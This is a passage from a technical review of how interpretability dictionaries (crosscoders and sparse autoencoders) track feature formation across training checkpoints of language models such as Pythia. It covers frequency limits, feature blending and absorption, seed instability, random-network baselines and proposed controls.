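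They also checked whether decoder length is a good measure of when a feature forms. For each checkpoint, they trained probes to predict from its activations alone whether an entry was active. The probes' errors had an average correlation of $-0.87$ with decoder length, which is good evidence that long decoder vectors usually correspond to directions the checkpoint already has. However, the crosscoder supplied the labels, so the test could not reveal features it had missed.

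### From word parts to grammatical groups

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, examined how models learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. Pythia-1B's accuracy on this task rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, then levelled off. They fitted a crosscoder with 16,384 entries to the checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens.

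For each entry and checkpoint, they estimated how much removing the entry would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb. They then divided the size of each effect by the sum of that entry's effect sizes over the three checkpoints.

| What activates the entry | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word part "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
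| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Detectors for grammatical groups replaced detectors for particular word parts. Some of the general detectors became important only after accuracy had levelled off, so tracking accuracy alone would have missed this change. With only three checkpoints, the study cannot show whether any dictionary entry appeared abruptly.

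During training, the dictionary entries for the multilingual model BLOOM-1B shifted from language-specific towards shared. After 6 billion tokens, one entry detected main verbs only in English. By 341 billion tokens, the most important entries for different languages overlapped more, especially for languages in Latin script, though for some of them the overlap dipped slightly before it rose. Hindi shared mostly punctuation entries with other languages.

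Bayazit and colleagues describe this as narrow features merging into general ones. This kind of crosscoder cannot show a single entry becoming broader, because each entry's strengths are the same at every checkpoint. A merger can only appear as narrow entries losing importance while a general entry gains it, and the same pattern would appear if the model had learned the general feature independently.

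In either case, the pattern differs from a blend splitting into its parts, because the "-ans" detector is more specific than the plural-noun detector that comes later. Any blends might be among the early entries that mattered for agreement but had no recognisable meaning. Those entries could also come from a poor fit, since early checkpoints are harder to interpret.

### The output layer has a timetable of its own

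A language model's last step multiplies its final activations by an output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted a crosscoder to these rows instead of to activations. In three Pythia models, the rows changed most between training steps 512 and 1,600, close to the turning point that Ge and colleagues found.

Individual entries did not all follow this timetable. In Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, some peaked early, some persisted and some emerged late. Nearly all of Pythia-6.9B's entries persisted, while most of OLMo-2-7B's emerged late. The classification also depended on which checkpoints the crosscoder was fitted to. In Pythia-1B, 24% of entries decayed early, but 0.02% did when the crosscoder was fitted only to checkpoints from step 256 onwards.

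He and colleagues tested how the rows come to reflect word meaning by training probes on Pythia-160M to recognise 35 categories of words, such as animals. Median accuracy rose from 50% to 87% over training, and every category was recognisable by step 1,000. They did not classify entries by whether they merge or split.

They also found that judging when a feature forms from a model's answers can give too late a date. By step 512, a probe on Pythia-6.9B's final activations could classify subjects as singular or plural almost perfectly, while the model's verb choices were still at chance.

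A further experiment compared three small models trained on the same text in the same order, with only the output matrix's learning rate changed. As that rate rose from a quarter of normal to four times normal, the median entry peaked earlier, at step 128, then 64, then 32. All the models had seen the same data at any given step, so the amount of data alone did not determine when these features developed. There was only one run for each learning rate.

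### How common a concept must be

A dictionary is more likely to have an entry for a concept that occurs often. Templeton and colleagues checked this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts of each kind. A concept had an even chance of having its own entry when its frequency was slightly below one over the number of live entries (those that still activate on some text). In the largest dictionary, which had about 12 million live entries, this frequency was roughly once in 12 million tokens. They estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion live entries to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

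A missing dictionary entry does not show that the model lacks the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of them. A combination of other entries may represent the rest, just as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

This limit excludes many of the facts in the previous section. A fact that appears 1,000 times in 41 billion of OLMo-7B's training tokens, often enough for a nearly linear relational map, occurs on average only once per 41 million tokens. If the same rule holds for OLMo-7B, even a dictionary with 12 million live entries would probably have no entry for that fact.

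Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, explain the role of frequency with a simple model. Suppose that each time a feature occurs, the loss is 1 if the dictionary misses it and only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ if the dictionary represents it. An entry for a feature with frequency $p$ then reduces the average loss by $p(1-\lambda)$, so the best dictionary with $N$ entries covers the $N$ most frequent features.

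The argument also matters for dating when features emerge. If a feature's size $s$ grows during training, the saving from giving it a dictionary entry grows roughly as $ps^2$. The feature gets an entry when this saving exceeds that of the least useful existing entry. Features could therefore appear abruptly and in order of strength across a series of dictionaries, even if every feature in the model grew smoothly from the start. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, used sparse autoencoders across checkpoints and model sizes and found clear thresholds at which features emerged. Without further controls, such thresholds could come from the model, the dictionary or both.

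If a concept varies continuously, like a position on a circle, a dictionary may use many narrow entries to cover it instead of using them for rarer concepts. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a dictionary with 100 million entries learned only 3 million features. They don't know whether this happens in real language models.

### One direction in the model, a blend in the dictionary

A dictionary that is too small can also blend concepts that the model represents separately. Suppose a model has two directions at right angles, one for financial transactions and one for fraud. Ordinary transactions make up 30% of passages and activate only the transaction direction. Fraudulent ones make up 10% and activate both directions, each with strength 1. The remaining passages activate neither. The model represents fraud perfectly, because the projection onto the fraud direction is 1 for fraudulent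 passages and 0 for all others.

Now fit a dictionary with only one entry, a vector of length 1 at an angle $\theta$ from the transaction direction towards the fraud direction. If this vector serves as both encoder and decoder, the average squared error is

$$0.3\sin^2\theta+0.1\,(1-\sin2\theta).$$

The minimum is at $\tan2\theta=2/3$, or $\theta\approx16.8$ degrees, so the best entry is a blend of 0.96 times the transaction direction and 0.29 times the fraud direction. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) analysed this case with the same probabilities in *Feature Hedging* and found that a sparsity penalty did not remove the blend.

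With a second entry, the dictionary has room for both concepts, but the penalty then favours a different kind of blend. The table shows the average error and the average penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$.

| Entries in the dictionary | Error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 0.100 | 0.40 |
| One blend of transaction and fraud | 0.070 | 0.41 |
| Transaction and fraud separately | 0 | 0.50 |
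| Transaction (silent on fraud), and transaction plus fraud | 0 | 0.44 |

The last two dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the final one uses a single entry for each fraudulent passage instead of two. Its fraud entry points halfway between the two directions, and its transaction entry does not activate on a quarter of all transactions.

In absorption, a specific dictionary entry takes over part of a general one, which then stays silent on some inputs it would otherwise cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in every language-model autoencoder tested. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, one entry was active on most words starting with S but silent on "short". A separate entry for "short" carried the information about its first letter. When Chanin and colleagues removed the starts-with-S direction from that separate entry, the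 entry no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer.

Absorption could explain some of the early detectors in Pythia-1B. An entry for "-ans" might affect verb agreement because its decoder vector includes a general plural direction. Removing that direction from the entry, as in the experiment with "short", would test this.

A larger dictionary reduces blending but divides concepts more finely. Templeton and colleagues found one entry for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. Finding more entries for a concept at a later checkpoint is therefore evidence of a change in the model only if the dictionaries are comparable. Chanin and colleagues found that blending in Gemma-2-2B was strongest in dictionaries with 4,096 entries or fewer, but they could still measure it in dictionaries with 65,536.

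### Random seeds, small samples and random networks

The random seed also affects which entries a dictionary contains. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries with about 131,000 entries on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the entries were shared across seeds. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the stable entries account for most of the reconstruction, while the unstable ones respond mainly to rare surface patterns. The unstable entries lie in subspaces that recur across seeds, but their directions within those subspaces differ, as they do for students in the universal phase.

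The dictionaries themselves also need enough training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on small samples of activations with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. They counted an entry as recovered if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same reference entry. For one type of dictionary on Gemma-2-2B, the share recovered was 2% with 5 million tokens, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million. Comparing two dictionaries trained on 500 million tokens with different seeds would show how much agreement to expect at best.

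A convincing interpretation of a dictionary entry does not show that the model learned a feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each entry, then used it to pick out the text that activated the entry. In many settings, especially with larger models, scores on this test were similar for trained and random networks.

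Text has regular structure, and a random network can preserve it. For instance, a random network gives every occurrence of a word the same starting vector, so a dictionary can find an entry for that word. When Heap and colleagues replaced the input vectors with fresh noise at every occurrence, the scores fell to near chance. In trained networks, the number of distinct tokens that activated an entry rose in later layers, while entries from random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few.

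### Telling late formation from late detection

If a dictionary entry first appears at step 10,000, the feature may have formed then, or the dictionary may have been unable to detect it earlier. Several controls would help distinguish these explanations.

| Control | If the feature formed late | If the dictionary detected it late |
|---|---|---|
| Train a probe on earlier checkpoints, using labels from outside the dictionary | fails until about the same step | succeeds earlier |
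| Use a larger dictionary, or fit it to text where the concept is more common | the date stays about the same | the date moves earlier |
| Add a known direction to earlier activations, as strong and as frequent as the later feature, and refit the dictionary | the dictionary finds it | the dictionary misses it |

The probe needs controls too. He and colleagues also trained probes on the untrained network, on the prompt's tokens alone, on random numbers, and on shuffled labels. If a probe does equally well on the untrained network, its success at an early checkpoint is no evidence of learning. Researchers should also test the probe on passages where the concept occurs without its usual companions, to rule out that it detects a blend of them.

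Changing the text used to fit the dictionary would also answer a question that Templeton and colleagues left open. They trained their dictionaries on text much like Claude 3 Sonnet's own training data, so they could not tell whether a concept lacked an entry because it was too rare in the model's training data or in the dictionary's. If a dictionary fitted to text that often mentions London boroughs found the missing ones in the same model, that would show that the model represented them and the original dictionary missed them.
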